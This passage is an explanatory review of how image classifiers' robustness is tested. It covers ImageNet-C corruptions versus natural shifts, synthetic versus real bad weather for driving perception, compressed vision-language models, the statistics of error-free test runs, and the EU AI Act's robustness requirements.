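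They drew thousands of random test sets from these groups and compared each network's loss of accuracy on them with its loss on five natural tests: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and a set of sketches. With six corruptions in the test set, the average correlation rose from 0.668 when the corruptions came from two groups to 0.716 when they came from all six. The correlation also rose with larger test sets, reaching 0.748 with three corruptions from every group. In sets of 12 corruptions, making the groups unequal in size lowered the correlation, from 0.740 to 0.680 in the most unequal sets.

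ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P averaged 0.702 and 0.650. The balanced sets were better at predicting performance on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and the sketches, but ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P were better for ImageNetV2, with 0.857 and 0.920 compared with 0.785 for the balanced sets. Laugros and colleagues say they don't know why ImageNetV2 differs.

These correlations are much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, but the two studies correlate different things. Laugros and colleagues use the plain loss of accuracy, without subtracting what clean accuracy would predict. They say the networks' clean accuracies were comparable, but the 21 networks range from a ResNet-18 to a much larger ResNeXt-101 pretrained on extra data, and include an adversarially trained ResNet-50. If stronger networks lose less accuracy on every test, the losses will correlate whether or not tolerating blur helps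 a network recognize sketches. Recalculating the figures with effective robustness would show how much of the 0.748 correlation remains after accounting for clean accuracy.

The balanced sets' advantage over ImageNet-C is also small, about 0.05 in correlation, and is based on only 21 networks. Laugros and colleagues show that the individual correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but not that one is higher than another. Their advice to cover many kinds of corruption in equal numbers still makes sense, since test designers don't know exactly which corruptions will appear in a camera's images.

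Most of a training method's gain on corrupted images can carry over to new photographs with the same kinds of corruption. Yang and colleagues applied corruptions to ImageNetV2's newer photographs. Their training method lowered a ResNet-50's mCE by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C and by 3.9 on the corrupted ImageNetV2.

### Networks trained on web images

Most of the networks in these comparisons learned from ImageNet. CLIP learned from images and captions collected from the web, and it can classify a picture by comparing it with written class names, without training on ImageNet's labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that using it this way reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%. No model in the study by Taori and colleagues reduced the gap nearly as much on ordinary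 photographs.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) traces the effect to the training data and rules out the number of images as the cause. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), however, reports that CLIP is not robust to synthetic shifts or adversarial attacks, and that its good results on natural shifts may come partly from overlap between its training data and the test sets.

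If so, a corruption score could be too pessimistic about a network trained on web images that already include thousands of sketches and odd camera angles. But Li and colleagues argue that such training data also includes ImageNet-C's corruptions, which could make the score too optimistic instead.

There seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the 204-model comparison on web-trained networks, with effective robustness measured on both synthetic and natural shifts. The recent work that comes nearest covers parts of it:

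- *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that large pretrained models do well on controlled datasets but are often less effective on real-world ones.
- Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edit, such as JPEG compression and contrast changes. They looked at the list of numbers that a model produces to describe an image, found that it was generally not robust to such edits, and could use its robustness to predict the damage to tasks such as classification.
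- *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares ways of training vision transformers. The order of the methods on natural shifts did not hold on ImageNet-C, where a fine-tuned network scored 75.5%, one trained from scratch 72.2%, and three that had learned from another network about 71%.

The ImageNet-C comparison in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* includes only one fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch, so another training run could change which one scores higher. One of the other networks gained 6.1 points on ImageNet-C just by finishing its training schedule, which is more than the gap between the methods. The finding also may not apply to networks trained on web images.

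### Driving in real fog and snow

In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to three datasets for object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object and names it. One of these, Cityscapes, contains street scenes photographed from a car. Standard detectors kept about 30 to 60% of their original performance on the corrupted images.

Later test sets cover laser scanners (lidar) as well as cameras. In 2023, Dong and colleagues applied 27 types of corruption to three driving datasets. Lidar measures distances and returns a cloud of points, so its corruptions include missing points and position errors, which don't occur in photographs. A system that combines the two sensors can also fail because their readings are not synchronized, even if each sensor works correctly.

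All of these corruptions are still simulated. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared them with real darkness and bad weather, using segmentation networks, which label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The networks were all trained on Cityscapes, then tested on the Cityscapes validation set with the 15 corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC, a collection of street scenes photographed at night and in fog, rain and snow.

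The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection over union. For each class, it divides the area where the prediction and the correct answer overlap by the total area that either covers, then averages over the classes. If a car covers 100 pixels and the network labels 80 pixels as car, 60 of them correctly, the score for that car is 60/120 = 50%.

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation across networks |
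|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Performance on synthetic snow explains about 75% of the variation between networks in real snow. Performance on synthetic fog explains only 12% of the variation in real fog, which synthetic frost predicts much better. One likely reason is that the synthetic fog does not vary with distance. The poor result for night driving is unsurprising, because ImageNet-C's brightness function only brightens images. The comparison includes no synthetic counterpart for real rain.

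Even on their own figures, Agnihotri and colleagues go too far in concluding that the average score over all corruptions is reliable enough to replace photographs of real bad weather. Someone choosing a network for a foggy place, for example, would learn little from its score on the fog corruption.

The correlations also don't account for clean accuracy. The networks range from older designs to recent ones, and a network that is more accurate on clean images will probably do better in both synthetic and real snow. A correlation also doesn't show whether networks lose as much accuracy in real snow as in synthetic snow. If every network lost 10 points in synthetic snow and 30 in real snow, the correlation could still be perfect. These tests can therefore help to choose between networks, but they can't predict how accurate the chosen one will be in real snow.

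*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) presents the same comparison in almost the same words, so it doesn't count as independent support.

### Models that take images and text

Vision-language models now do many jobs that once needed a separate classifier, and companies often shrink them to run on phones or in vehicles. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared two such models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 7 billion parameters and was stored at reduced precision (4 bits per weight). SmolVLM2-500M has about a fifteenth as many parameters.

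Erol's corruption test used only 100 images, all of which both models had classified correctly, and applied one moderate Gaussian blur. Both models then got 97 right. Each model's three-point drop has a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 7 points, so the test shows only that this blur does little harm to either model on images that both classify correctly without it. It can't show that the two are equally robust.

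Erol also ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B at its usual 16-bit precision. On the blurred images, it and the 4-bit version both scored 97%. Before blurring, the 16-bit version also scored 97%, while the 4-bit version scored 100% because Erol had kept only images that it got right. He takes the 4-bit version's drop as a sign that compression makes the model more sensitive to blur, but his selection of images is a simpler explanation.

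Larger benchmarks give a better idea of how much damage alterations can do. According to Erol's summary, MMRobust-Bench applies 14 corruptions to seven existing benchmarks and finds only a weak correlation between robustness and accuracy. Saxena and colleagues' VLM-RobustBench tests 133 alterations and found a drop of 33.9 points for one model, which a test using a single blur at one strength would have missed. But these benchmarks also edit existing images, so, as with ImageNet-C, it is unclear how well the results carry over to real photographs.

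### What a run without errors can prove

The most direct way to find out how a system performs in use is to sample images from that use, label them and count the errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent images produce no errors at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. A run without errors rules out, at 95% confidence, every p for which this chance is below 5%. The highest error rate left is

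$$p_{max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a classifier makes no errors on 3,000 images, the upper limit on its error rate is about 0.1%. One error would raise the limit to about 0.16%, and three errors to about 0.26%. To show an error rate below one in a million, a tester would need about three million images without an error.

The calculation assumes that the images are independent of one another, and corrupted copies of a photograph are not. Forty photographs in ImageNet-C's 75 versions also make 3,000 images. But if a classifier recognises a bus in light fog, it will probably recognise the same bus in light frost. A standard approximation for the number of independent images that such a test is worth is

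$$n_{eff}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

where m is the number of copies per photograph and r is the correlation between errors on copies of the same one. With m = 75 and r = 0.3, the 3,000 images are worth about 129, and a perfect score only limits the error rate to about 2.3%. If the copies always succeed or fail together, there are really just 40 images, and the limit is 7.2%. Neighbouring frames from a roadside camera have the same problem, because a parked van may appear in hundreds of them.

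The images also have to come from the place and period that the tester wants to draw conclusions about. ImageNet-C's photographs weren't sampled from the roadside, and its mix of corruptions doesn't match the weather there. Using all 50,000 photographs makes the error rate very precise, but it is still the error rate for a collection of images that no deployed system will receive.

Even a proper sample can contain too few images of a rare condition to measure the classifier's error rate in it accurately. If fog appears in 1% of the camera's images, a sample of 3,000 will include about 30 in fog. A classifier that gets all 30 right could still have an error rate of up to 9.5% in fog. The tester can collect extra foggy images and report the result for fog separately, then weight it by 1% when calculating the overall error rate. A corruption test may help the tester decide which conditions need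 extra images.

The result can also become outdated when the incoming images change. In the Street View test, an older camera and earlier years made little difference, but a new country doubled the error rate. If a city moves its cameras or the software supplier changes how it compresses images, the 3,000 old photographs no longer represent what the classifier receives, and someone has to draw a new sample.

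### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to maintain it throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which would include a fogged lens. They must also resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses, and the article specifically mentions adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err.

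Under a 2026 amendment, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as certain biometric and law-enforcement systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to a car's vision system, because the Act leaves cars to the separate rules on vehicle approval.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not specify a test set, perturbation budget or minimum score. Providers must state in the system's instructions how accurate it is and which metrics they used, and the European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Technical standards may eventually specify these details. Until then, a provider could include ImageNet-C or AutoAttack results in its evidence, but it would still have to explain why they are relevant to the system's intended use.
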